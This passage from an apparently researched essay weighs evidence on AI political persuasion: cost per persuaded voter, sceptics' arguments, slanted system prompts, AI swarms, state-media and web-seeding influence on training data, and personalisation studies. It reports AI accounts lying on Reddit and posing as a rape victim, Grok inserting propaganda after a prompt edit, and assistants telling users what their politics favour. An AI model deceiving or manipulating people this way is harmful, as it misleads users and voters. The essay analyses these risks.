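| Chatbot, Meta users paid $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific participants | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

Simon gives the top of the chatbot's range as $75. A "persuaded voter" here is one extra person who agrees with a policy statement a month later, which is less than winning a vote.

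The comparison depends heavily on the 0.05 figure. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of a video's effect in a survey would survive in ordinary life, where people get distracted. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. They used the lowest because real-world persuasion is so often minimal, which reduced the video's estimated effect from 5 points to 0.05. They made no such reduction for the chatbot. By their method, a video that keeps a fraction *k* of its survey effect costs 1/*k* dollars per supporter, so it is cheaper than any of the chatbots once it keeps a little over 2%. At the median estimate of 14%, it costs about $7 per supporter.

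Almost all of the chatbot's cost comes from finding people to talk to it. Running the model accounts for about 5 cents of the $3.68, so even a free model would barely change the price. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering a dollar, only 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. If the chatbot raises support among them by 5 percentage points, it gains between four and five supporters for every 10,000 people who saw the advertisement. The most pessimistic expert guessed that the YouTube video gains five per 10,000 views.

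These figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that chatbots have a qualitatively new power over voters. At best, the chatbot costs about half as much as television-style advertising, and a less pessimistic assumption about advertising makes advertising the cheaper option. A sensible campaign manager would treat the chatbot as one more way to reach voters.

The estimate covers only the effect per dollar, not whether opponents and journalists could see what the chatbot was telling people. It also includes the cost of recruiting strangers, which the maker of an assistant that people already use would not have to pay. If each conversation then cost 5 cents and raised support by 5 percentage points, each added supporter would cost a dollar. That assumes people respond to a pitch slipped into a conversation about something else as they do to an open argument. This is doubtful, because *Eight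 weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) found that eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes about a tenth as far as one open conversation.

### The missing effects

Tadepalli argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency can now use an AI that persuades better than the best humans, the effects should be visible, and he can't find them.

Tadepalli starts with the 2026 midterms, in which campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it by Republicans. Republicans lost heavily, and the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. If the advertisements had worked, Republicans should have gained ground late in the campaign and beaten their polls. His next example is foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT. OpenAI's first report on them covered five, and none scored above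 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations reach real audiences. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Investigators also found hundreds of fake social media accounts arguing that the chipmaker Nvidia should be free to sell to China, and Tadepalli doubts that they changed anyone's mind.

His explanation is that experiments offer "easy-mode persuasion". The participants have volunteered their attention, which a canvasser would first have to win. They also probably don't hold their views very strongly, and they trust the source by default.

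Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, reached a similar judgement in October for the research organisation Forethought. The article ranks persuaders in tiers, from the median person, through the median professional working at their own trade (a salesperson making sales, a diplomat negotiating), to the best humans alive and then systems better than any human. Linch's best guess is that current AI falls between the median person and the median professional. Persuasion here includes deception, building relationships and starting movements as well as winning arguments. Linch thinks AI already beats professionals in short text conversations. The lower overall estimate is an informed guess, because it gives more weight to a general impression of the world than to the experiments.

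*Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch, 2026), a follow-up in December, adds more useful evidence. It notes that people in persuasion-heavy jobs have taken up language models at about the normal rate for office work, and much more slowly than software engineers. Sales teams can count their sales, so if AI made people much better at selling, firms would notice within months and rush to buy it, even if customers noticed nothing. Slow habits and legal caution could explain some of the delay. Still, ordinary uptake in sales, where the loop should work best, is some evidence against Rosenberg's argument.

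### What successful manipulation would look like

Election results are a much poorer way to measure persuasion. If AI advertising had gained Republicans half a point after the final polls, while everything else in those weeks cost them four and a half, Democrats would have beaten the polls by four points, as they did. In an election with ten million votes, half a point is 50,000 votes, which is enough to decide a close race but far too few to detect within a polling error. Persuasion before the final polls would not show up as an error, because the polls would already include it. Tadepalli's evidence therefore rules out little more than a large, late swing from AI advertising.

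Most of the spending also went on advertisements. An AI-generated advertisement is still a static message, so its failure shows that making propaganda more cheaply doesn't make it more effective. This supports the sceptics on mass propaganda but doesn't test the claim about manipulating individuals. The text-message chatbots did test that claim, but it was hard to get people to reply to them.

The record of influence operations has another gap, because OpenAI can describe only the operations it catches. The scale also gives higher scores to operations that spread publicly, so an operator who quietly befriended 40 officials would score close to zero even if the operation was succeeding.

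Simon and Altay expect that people would notice all but the subtlest attempts by an AI company to steer its users, and that a public and political backlash would follow. They point out that large influence operations on the major platforms often come to light, but the known cases don't show how many others went undetected. Their argument is more convincing for a company that slants its assistant for everybody than for a small operation with a few hundred targets, because many of the company's employees would know and millions of users could compare answers.

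Averages can also hide effects. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* criticises social media research for concentrating on the average effect across all users. It describes a large field experiment in which a campaign had no average effect but changed turnout within particular groups. Coppock and his colleagues looked for such differences and found little, but their participants were a cross-section of Americans watching ordinary advertisements, not people a campaign had picked out as easy to discourage from voting. A campaign can also keep people from voting without changing their opinion of any candidate.

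Some successful AI influence would not look political. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) lists recent reports of AI-enabled influence, including state-linked actors who used AI to build false identities and get hired as IT workers by Western companies. Opinion polls would not detect these deceptions. AISI adds that such cases don't show how effective AI influence is, because a list of known successes leaves out the failures. Tadepalli limits his argument to politics and social media.

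### Models that improve

The sceptics' evidence comes from the models of 2024 to 2026. AISI expects models to keep getting more persuasive, perhaps more through further training after a model is built than through larger models. Linch also thinks experiments may understate how persuasive existing models can be, partly because of ethical limits on researchers.

Linch's example involves r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. When OpenAI had contractors rate arguments that GPT-4o wrote in the style of the forum, the model scored at about the 78th percentile of human contributors. Researchers in Zurich then had GPT-4o post on the forum itself without telling users, and its accounts reached the 98th percentile. The accounts also lied freely, and one posed as a rape victim. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, since the contractors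 judged the quality of the writing and the forum's users reported whether they had changed their minds. Even so, the gap suggests that experiments without deception can underestimate how persuasive a model is when it is free to deceive.

A sceptic would answer that r/ChangeMyView is about the best place to persuade people, because everyone who posts there has agreed to listen and asked for an argument. Being better at arguing doesn't help a model persuade people who never open the chat. In the water-tax example, even a model that won over everyone who heard it out would gain only 50 lasting votes from 10,000 texts.

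This answer assumes that getting attention is a separate problem that better AI won't solve. Linch disagrees and counts seizing attention as part of persuasion. The list of the best human persuaders includes Donald Trump, for his television appearances and tweets, and he has no trouble getting attention. In December, Linch judged it reasonably likely that AI would soon be more persuasive than the best humans. A system substantially better at politics than Bill Clinton would meet that standard, even without hypnosis or irresistible arguments.

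People's attention would still be limited, and rival campaigns would have similar models, so each side could take back much of what the other gained. But a company that already runs the assistant or the newsfeed doesn't have to compete for its users' attention before it starts to influence them. Tadepalli leaves that case out of his argument, noting that an AI in control of a platform could manipulate its recommendations.

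## The case that the greater danger lies in control over whole populations

A third group of writers worries most about control of a platform or model that everyone uses. They are less concerned with how strongly a machine can influence one person than with how many people it influences in the same direction, through things those people share: a popular model, the apparent opinion of a crowd, or the text that every model learns from. In *Can AI persuade us?*, Hinds, Bocheva and Hajszan suggest that the main risk may be the scale, speed and coordination of AI content, even if each message has only a modest effect.

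### Why a small shared push can beat large separate ones

Imagine 10 million voters choosing between candidates A and B. A company slants the chatbot they all use, which makes each voter one percentage point more likely to choose A. On average, A gains 10,000,000 × 0.01 = 100,000 votes.

Suppose instead that each voter had a separate manipulator who was ten times as powerful but tossed a coin to decide which candidate to support. About half of the voters would become ten points more likely to choose A, and the rest ten points less likely. These changes would almost cancel out, leaving a net change that depends on chance and grows only with the square root of the number of voters. Its typical size (one standard deviation) would be 0.1 × √10,000,000, or about 316 votes. The weaker influence would therefore change the result about 300 times as much.

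Real manipulators don't choose sides at random, and even a slight lean towards one side makes a large difference. If 55% of them back A and 45% back B, A gains 10,000,000 × 0.1 × (0.55 − 0.45) = 100,000 votes, as many as from the slanted chatbot.

The number of separate controllers also matters. Suppose 100 companies each run the assistants used by 100,000 voters, and each company picks a side at random. If *N* voters are split equally among *k* controllers, and each controller moves its own voters by *d*, the typical net change is *d* × *N* / √*k*. Here that is 0.1 × 10,000,000 / 10, or 100,000 votes again. The companies haven't coordinated, but 100 random choices cancel out much less completely than 10 million.

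### One change of instructions

The owner of a chatbot can try to influence all its users at once by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone edited the prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. For a few hours, Grok kept bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes how a baseball podcast asked Grok about a player's statistics and received an answer followed by a monologue about attacks on white farmers. When another user asked why it was obsessed with the topic, Grok replied that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the subject, according to SpaceDaily.

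xAI said that the edit was unauthorised and had told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Its process for reviewing prompt changes "was circumvented", according to the company's statement in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The company promised to publish its prompts, tighten its reviews and monitor Grok around the clock. It had also blamed an unauthorised edit for an incident in February, as The Decoder (2025) pointed out. In July it removed another instruction after Grok had begun to produce toxic posts and to name itself after Hitler, an episode described in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

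The May episode shows how many people one edit can reach, but it isn't evidence that the edit persuaded them. A rant about farmers in answer to a question about baseball probably convinced few people. It was also easy to spot, which fits Simon and Altay's expectation that users would notice most attempts to steer them.

A subtler instruction would be harder to spot. If Grok had only put one side's best argument first whenever someone asked about South African land reform, users would have had no odd replies to post online. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) notes that several parties can change a system prompt at any time, while users see neither the change nor its effects. It reproduces edits that xAI made to one Grok prompt within a week. One edit told Grok to rely on its own analysis rather than the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok, an apparent safeguard that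 anyone able to add it could also delete.

The owners of AI systems may benefit from slanted answers without meddling in elections. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) reports that some AI systems play down their creators' controversies, which a user would be unlikely to notice from a single answer.

### Faking a consensus

People who don't own a popular model can still use AI to fake the opinion of a crowd. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) describes how this might work. A malicious swarm is a set of AI-controlled accounts that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal in different voices, and adapt to people's reactions. It needs little human supervision and can operate on several platforms. Platforms used to catch networks of fake accounts because the accounts behaved too much alike, but the accounts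 in a swarm could use different slang, faces and posting hours.

Suppose a resident reads 50 comments about the water tax on a local forum, and 40 of them oppose it. The town seems united against the tax. But if the large water users' swarm wrote 35 of those 40, real residents favour the tax by ten comments to five. The fake comments mislead through their number, so none of them needs a good argument.

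Schroeder and colleagues say that people update their opinions based more on what their peers seem to think than on evidence. They connect this to the "wisdom of crowds", the finding that many people's combined judgements can be more accurate than an expert's. Combining judgements helps only when people make them independently, so that their errors tend to cancel out like the coin tosses. A swarm leads many people to the same error. Once they repeat it to others, even their sincere comments are no longer independent evidence.

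A false consensus need not reach everyone directly. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) consider Africa, where about 36% of people used the internet in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide. The people online include many of the journalists, officials and teachers whose posts feed radio talk shows. If they mistake a swarm's posts for national opinion, they can pass the mistake on to listeners who have never seen the posts and cannot check who wrote them.

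The same paper finds no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are already running influence operations at scale, and it expects operations run jointly by people and AI systems to come first. In the best-known operation from before generative AI, Russia's Internet Research Agency ran Twitter accounts in 2016, but 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues argue that human labour limited the agency's speed and ability to experiment, and that AI could remove those limits. But AI might not widen the audience. If most people never saw the posts, producing more of them could just increase how many the same 1% see.

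The two campaigns in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) show what state-linked operators were doing with AI in the meantime. According to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), Russian operators ran a fake research centre that claimed to study relations between India and Latin America. They recruited local researchers, who apparently did not know whom they were working for and wrote much of what the centre published. The operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. Some of these fakes reached enough people that fact-checkers examined them and officials denied them.

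The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles about the US-Iran conflict in roughly a dozen outlets, one of which had almost two million Facebook followers. They also generated batches of social media comments, the part of the campaign most like a swarm, but these drew few likes, views or replies and seem to have achieved the least. The articles had a better chance of influencing people because they appeared in outlets that already had an audience and a reputation.

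OpenAI said that both campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. This closely matches the sceptics' description of old propaganda with a cheaper tool. In August, OpenAI had described another elaborate campaign, this one Russian. It was built around a website with copied academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that favoured Russia, but it reached relatively small audiences.

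OpenAI's reports may miss swarms, however. The researcher Lukasz Olejnik argues in TechLetters' *AI propaganda factories* that serious operators will avoid ChatGPT, because OpenAI can detect and shut them down. They can run small open models on their own machines instead. Olejnik tested such models on ordinary hardware and found that they could keep up a consistent political persona through an exchange of replies. This makes an undetected swarm feasible, though it doesn't show that anyone has built one or that it would persuade people.

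### A slant that everyone inherits

Models can also give their users a common slant without anyone editing a prompt or running fake accounts. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, trace one such slant to models' training data. They compared Chinese state-scripted and state-curated news with the Chinese portion of a large public training dataset. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total, shared long passages with the state material, about 41 times as many as came from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%, depending on the term. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most of the state's wording reached the dataset through other websites.

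To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers further trained a small open model on different kinds of Chinese documents. After training on just 6,400 state-scripted articles, the model gave more favourable answers about China's government than the original did almost 80% of the time. The original model had answered that China was an autocracy, while the retrained one answered that it was not and used the term "people's democracy". Other news on the same topics had a weaker effect, so training on Chinese news does not fully explain the result.

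Nobody outside the companies can repeat this experiment on a commercial model, so the evidence about those models is indirect. Across 37 countries, commercial models described governments more favourably in the languages of countries with more state control of the media. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each of their six studies, taken alone, has other possible explanations, and they think the influence has so far been unintentional. The original audits used models from 2023 and 2024, but Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, reports that newer models complete memorised phrases from state media substantially more often.

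The problem may be worse in languages with little other text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) finds that state media makes up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur. A reader of a state newspaper at least knows who publishes it, but a chatbot's user may not know that an answer draws on state media. This is because models "separate the message from the messenger", as Brandon Stewart, another of the Nature paper's researchers, puts it in Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026).

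Competition between models offers only partial protection. If six equally popular models each moved its share of the 10 million voters by one percentage point in a random direction, the typical net change would be 0.01 × 10,000,000 / √6, or about 41,000 votes. If all six had learned the same slant from the same web pages, the change would be 100,000 votes. *Large Language Models as Instruments of Power* (Chaudhary and Penn, 2024) uses the term "algorithmic monoculture" for the spread of one perspective through many uses of AI.

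Some people already try to plant material in the text that AI models use. Schroeder and colleagues describe a pro-Kremlin network called Pravda, which copies articles across hundreds of websites. The sites are awkward to use and have few human visitors, which suggests that they are mainly meant for the software that collects text for AI. Any slant introduced this way could last until a company retrains its model.

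Chatbots that search the web are quicker to influence. The New York Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026) describes the case of Dustin Lloyd, a Democratic primary candidate for Missouri's legislature in 2026. A chatbot first recommended his opponent, citing her focus on small businesses, but favoured Lloyd after he added questions and answers about himself to his website. The research company Caucus AI found that new text on Wikipedia could appear in a chatbot's answer in about 12 minutes.

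Consultants now sell a more systematic version. The Jerusalem Post's *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters*, a Reuters story from October 2026, describes a consulting firm's pitch to Mike Minogue, the Republican candidate for governor of Massachusetts. The firm proposed hundreds of policy pages written for chatbots, paid placements on sites that models already cite, and posts on Reddit. It would track the chatbots' answers and keep changing the content until the answers reflected his platform.

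This is Rosenberg's control loop with a chatbot as the target instead of a person. The loop's main weakness is that a manipulator can't see what a voter believes, but a consultant can check a chatbot by asking it the same question a hundred times and reading the answers. If the consultant succeeds, the changed answers reach everyone who asks the chatbot that question, including people who would never open a message from the campaign.

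There is still little evidence that such methods work. Chatbots can answer the same question differently on different days, so Lloyd's two answers prove little. A team led by Brad Parscale, Donald Trump's former campaign manager, built websites to influence AI answers for Israel and says that popular systems are using them. But the team gave no public data, and when Axios tested the sites for *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026), ChatGPT cited none of them. Rival campaigns can also edit their own pages, and journalists can read what each side has posted.

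A changed answer also has to change votes. About 25% of eligible American voters have asked a chatbot about a candidate while deciding how to vote, according to the head of the National Conference on Citizenship. At that rate, 2.5 million of the 10 million voters in the example would ask, and the slant would have to move them by four points on average to produce 100,000 votes. That seems a lot to expect in a presidential race, where ordinary campaigning changes few votes, but less so in a state legislative primary, where voters may know nothing else about the candidates.

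Mistakes can spread the same way without a campaign behind them. Just before the 2026 midterms, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates. Before Scotland's election in May, the think tank Demos found errors in more than a third of AI answers about the vote, including invented candidates and scandals.

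### Central control, delivered personally

Personal manipulation and mass control may not be alternatives. Ellul held that propaganda addresses the individual and the mass at the same time and cannot separate the two. Radio listeners sit at home alone, but they know they are hearing what everyone else hears. The broadcaster cares about each of them as part of that audience.

On this view, tailoring is a way to exert central control. An AI talks to a widow about roadworks and to her landlord about his margins, and both end up opposing a water tax. The same group of water users set that goal for both conversations, which otherwise have almost nothing in common.

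The two dangers multiply. If *d* is the average size of the push on each voter, and *c* is the share of pushes towards A minus the share towards B, then A's expected gain is *N* × *d* × *c*. Personalisation might raise *d*, while central control can raise *c*. A one-point push towards A on all 10 million voters gives A 100,000 votes. If tailoring increased the pushes to ten points, all still towards A, the gain would be a million. If pushes towards A and B were equally common, the expected gain would be zero however well the tailoring worked.

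Today's assistants already combine a central policy with personalised answers. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 conversations with systems from six developers. The scripted users differed only in their politics, which they revealed in small talk before asking about a topic and pressing twice for a direct answer. On abortion, OpenAI's GPT agreed with users of every political identity, while Google's Gemma refused to take a position with anyone. Anthropic's Claude took a position with 35% of strongly conservative users and almost nobody else. Grok sided with conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers.

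All six agreed with users about whether pineapple belongs on pizza. Timoneda concludes that their restraint on politics is a policy, not a lack of ability. Developers create such policies partly through deliberate rules and partly through training, which may have effects they don't intend. Either way, the policy determines whether the AI answers and what it says, based on the topic and the user's politics. The AI's owner can change thousands of different conversations by changing the policy once.

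Timoneda found that between two versions, Grok stopped agreeing with liberal users about abortion but kept agreeing with conservatives. Its average position did not change, so an audit that measured only the average would have missed the shift. Users could have missed it too, since each saw only their own conversation. This is better evidence than the "white genocide" episode that an assistant's political behaviour can change unnoticed, although the study measured what the systems said and not whether they changed anyone's mind.

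Central control over an assistant need not push a whole population in one direction. One company set the policy behind GPT's answers, but an assistant that agrees with everybody pushes liberals and conservatives in opposite directions. That might harden both sides' views without changing an election's result.

Ellul's account doesn't fully fit chatbots, although a chatbot with a fixed political goal resembles his party canvasser. Unlike his radio listeners, chatbot users don't know what others are hearing, which matters for the later question of how private messages affect a group.

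### Harm without a controller

A whole population could also lose influence without anyone directing the process. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work and thought. If AI replaces that work and thought, the systems will be under less pressure to serve people. A state funded by taxes on AI companies, for example, has little incentive to keep its citizens represented. Companies could then use their growing wealth to sway policy and public opinion towards replacing even more people.

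Kulveit and colleagues think that this could become irreversible without any AI system or human group planning it. Their argument is a chain of predictions, and it could fail if people kept enough ownership or political power to change course. If they are right, stopping every propagandist would not be enough, because people could lose control of their institutions without being manipulated.

The argument from correlation also has a problem when there is no controller. The figure of 316 votes is small because pushes towards A and B cancel out. Few harms to individuals cancel out in this way. Suppose 10 million people use assistants that sometimes encourage bad decisions, and one user in a thousand loses £1,000 as a result. Ten thousand people lose £10 million between them. These losses add up even if some people bought worthless shares and others sold good ones in a panic.

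A system built to keep people talking could exploit their weaknesses and cause those losses without anyone intending it. The argument from correlation is a good reason to watch whoever controls a shared channel when the outcome depends on a total, such as the vote count in an election, but it gives no reason to think that uncoordinated harm is small.

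## Does tailoring a message to the person make it more persuasive?

The vote estimates for slanted chatbots allowed for tailoring to raise the effect on each voter from one percentage point to ten. Nothing in the experiments supports a tenfold increase. Most trials that compare tailored with untailored messages find a small gain or none. The popular belief in a large gain comes in large part from a company that sold tailored messaging.

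### What Cambridge Analytica sold

Cambridge Analytica, an offshoot of the British company SCL, worked for Ted Cruz and then Donald Trump in the 2016 presidential race. That September its chief executive, Alexander Nix, told a conference in New York that the firm could predict the personality of every adult in the United States and tailor advertisements to it. In his example, advertisements for gun rights would show anxious voters a burglar's hand coming through a broken window, and voters who cared about family and tradition a man and a child out shooting ducks.

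Cambridge Analytica got personality data from Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, who in 2014 paid a few hundred thousand people to take a personality test linked to a Facebook app. Facebook's rules at the time let the app collect data about their friends too, and Facebook estimated that this brought the total to as many as 87 million people. Kogan could work out which Facebook "likes" went with which traits among the test-takers, then guess their friends' traits from their likes. Christopher Wylie, a former employee of the firm, described the scheme to newspapers in March 2018, and many readers concluded that it had helped elect Trump.

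Regulators confirmed the misuse of data. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission ruled that Cambridge Analytica had deceived the app's users, and Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion over its privacy practices. The evidence for the firm's claims about persuasion was much weaker. Cambridge Analytica executives admitted in 2017 that they had not used personality profiles for Trump. Cruz's campaign tried them, but it stopped using the firm's data after losing the South Carolina primary. Britain's Information Commissioner, whose staff had searched the firm's offices, reported in 2020 that the firm mostly used standard methods and widely available software, and that some people who worked there had doubted its models.

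Kogan told colleagues in 2018 that his scores were six times as likely to get everything wrong about a person as to get everything right. He had an obvious interest in making the scores look useless, but the Cruz campaign's experience also suggests they were inaccurate. Cambridge Analytica probably didn't have accurate data, so we can learn little from the affair about what tailoring could achieve with it.

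### Why the gain may be small

A campaign that doesn't tailor its messages can still send everyone its best one. The gain from tailoring is whatever it adds to that. Let *τᵢ(m)* be the effect of message *m* on person *i*, in percentage points. The gain, *G*, is then

*G* = average over *i* of [max over *m* of *τᵢ(m)*] − max over *m* of [average over *i* of *τᵢ(m)*]

In the first term, each person gets the message that works best on them. In the second, everyone gets the single message with the highest average effect.

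Suppose half of the town's residents are pensioners and half are parents. Message A says the water tax will cost each household £120 a year, and message B says the money could have paid for a swimming pool.

| Message | Effect on pensioners | Effect on parents | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to everyone | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| B to everyone | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| A to pensioners, B to parents | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |

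Tailoring moves the town by 5.5 points instead of 5, a gain of half a point, even though the two groups respond best to different messages. If parents had also responded best to A, the gain would have been zero. *G* is positive only if people differ in which message works best on them, not just in how easy they are to persuade. In Coppock, Hill and Vavreck's 59 experiments, campaign advertisements had similar effects on Democrats, Republicans and independents, which suggests that such differences are modest in politics.

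The half point also assumes that the campaign never mistakes a pensioner for a parent. If it identifies each person correctly with probability *p*, the average effect becomes

½ × [6*p* + 3(1 − *p*) + 5*p* + 4(1 − *p*)] = 3.5 + 2*p*

This exceeds 5 only when *p* is above 0.75. If the labels are no more accurate than a coin toss, the tailored campaign moves people by 4.5 points, and sending everyone the leaflet about cost would work better. Based on Kogan's account of his data, Cambridge Analytica's clients could have had labels that inaccurate.

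A campaign using generative AI can write a new message for every resident. That gives it far more than two messages to choose from, so each person's best message should be better. Some of the new messages may also work well on everybody, which would improve the best single message to send to everyone too.

An average can also hide a large gain among a few people. Suppose one resident in a hundred has a private fear, and a message that exploits it moves that person by 30 points instead of 5. The average gain across all hundred residents is 25 ÷ 100 = 0.25 points. Most surveys would be too small to detect that, but someone trying to manipulate that one resident would still get the full 25-point gain.

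Campaigns can also use personal data to choose whom to contact. Skipping people who have already made up their minds saves money without making the messages more persuasive. This, rather than tailoring, may explain some of microtargeting's commercial success.

### Messages matched to a profile

Academic psychology gave Cambridge Analytica's pitch some credibility. In a 2017 paper, Sandra Matz and colleagues reported on Facebook campaigns that reached more than 3.5 million people and matched advertisements to personality traits. One cosmetics advertisement, for example, had a version for extraverts and another for introverts. Matched advertisements led to up to 50% more purchases than mismatched ones. Critics replied that Facebook's software had chosen which users within each audience saw each advertisement, so the groups were not properly random and might have differed in other ways.

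In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) tested whether ChatGPT could write persuasive messages tailored to people's psychological traits. Across four studies with 1,788 people in total, they gave ChatGPT a short prompt that named or described a trait. People with that trait generally found the matched messages more persuasive than unmatched ones. Almog Simchon and colleagues (2024) found a similar but small advantage for political advertisements matched to how open people were to new experiences.

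Both teams relied heavily on asking people how persuasive a message was, which is easier than measuring whether it changed their minds. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, warn that such ratings may overstate real persuasion. For example, a widow may rate a letter highly because it is about her garden, but still think that the pipes need replacing.

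*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies comparing AI-written advertisements with human-written ones. In the first, 400 people compared advertisements written for their personality type by AI and by human experts, and they split about evenly, with 51.1% preferring the AI's version. In the second, 800 people compared advertisements that used appeals meant to work on anyone, such as expert authority or scarcity, and 59.1% preferred the AI's version. Both studies compared AI with human writers rather than tailored advertisements with untailored ones, so neither measures the gain from tailoring. But if AI beats human writers only when it writes for everybody, cheap AI copy makes untailored messages harder for tailored ones to beat.

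In 2023, Ben Tappin and colleagues came closest to measuring *G* itself. They tested a range of political messages on one set of people, used the results to predict which message would work best on each type of person, and then tried their choices on new participants. In the first of their two studies, the targeted messages were on average at least 70% more persuasive than the alternatives, which included sending everyone the best single message. This large gain appeared mainly on one of the two policies they tested. Using more than one personal characteristic to choose the message had no detectable further benefit. If that holds generally, a campaign gets most of the available benefit from a single fact about each voter, and the thousands of data points that Nix boasted about add little.

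A year later, Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts used GPT-4 to write the messages. They added 8,587 people's demographic and political details to its prompts as each person took the survey. The tailored messages moved opinion by 4.83 points and the untailored ones by 6.20. The gap could easily have been chance (p = 0.226), but tailoring showed no advantage, and changing the number and type of details made no difference.

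*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle et al., 2025) compared four approaches in two experiments: a generic message, a customised message, a debate with a chatbot, and a chatbot interview meant to get people to persuade themselves. According to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026), the debate lasted six turns, and the chatbot gave counterarguments and asked follow-up questions to make people think hard. All four approaches changed attitudes, but neither customisation nor conversation did much better than the generic message.

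### Three ways of using personal data

Argyle's experiments may have been too small to detect a modest advantage. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had much less of that problem in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025, later published in *Science*), because they recruited 76,977 British adults to talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The figures of 41% and 52% that Felix Simon reports come from this study, although his article gives a lower number of participants.

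Each participant rated their agreement with statements about an issue and explained their view in writing, then talked to a model that argued for a set position. Participants had to take at least two turns and could take up to ten. On average, they took seven turns over nine minutes.

Across three experiments, the researchers tried three methods of personalisation:

1. *Adding data to the prompt.* The model's instructions included the participant's starting score and written explanation.
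2. *Training on personal data.* The researchers trained models further on earlier conversations that had proved persuasive. About half of these came with data about the participant: the starting score, the explanation and nine other items, including age, party, political knowledge, trust in AI and how much the issue mattered to them.
3. *Choosing replies with personal data.* At every turn the model drafted 12 or 20 possible replies, and a second model, trained to predict changes of opinion, picked the most promising one. For a random half of participants, this second model could also use their personal data.

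Using personal data added an average of 0.43 percentage points across all three methods (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method gained more than one point in any experiment. The average conversation moved people by 9.4 points, so personal data accounted for about a twentieth of the effect. Even the third method, which applied the data afresh to every reply, did no better.

Other changes increased persuasion far more than personalisation did. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 2.29 points more persuasive than telling it to be as persuasive as possible. One version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than another, although the two differed only in OpenAI's post-training. Across prompts, each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, so knowing a participant's politics and demographics added roughly as much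 persuasion as one and a half extra claims. This is only a correlation, and not all of the claims were true. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) likewise attributes AI's advantage over expert human persuaders to the quantity of information it supplies.

The researchers also tested two tactics that adapt to the listener. Moral reframing presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing draws out the listener's views before making an argument. Both were significantly less persuasive than simply instructing the chatbot to be persuasive. This may be because a chatbot that spends time asking about someone's values has less time to give them facts.

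These results are strong evidence against the idea that a political chatbot becomes much more persuasive once it has information about the voter. They are less informative about manipulation in Susser and colleagues' sense, which targets weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. Age, party and trust in AI are not weaknesses in themselves, and the researchers did not try to identify participants' fears, debts or griefs.

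### Debates in which the data helped

Francesco Salvi and colleagues reached a more worrying result in an experiment with 900 people, which PsyPost describes in *Scientists demonstrate that AI's superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality*. Each participant debated either another person or GPT-4 online on an assigned topic, in a fixed sequence of opening, rebuttal and conclusion. In some debates, the opponent was given the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

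When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher than when the opponent was a human without it. GPT-4 was the more persuasive of the two 64.4% of the time, excluding cases where they were equally persuasive. Without the information, GPT-4's lead over humans was smaller and not statistically significant (p = 0.31 in the early version of the paper, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*). Human debaters were no more persuasive when they had the same data.

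GPT-4's lead over humans was significant when it had data about the people it debated and non-significant when it didn't, but that doesn't mean the two versions differed significantly from each other. Only about 150 people debated the version that had their data, and the 95% confidence interval for its advantage over humans ran from 26% to 161%. Hackenburg and colleagues, by contrast, had enough participants to measure a gain of less than half a point fairly precisely.

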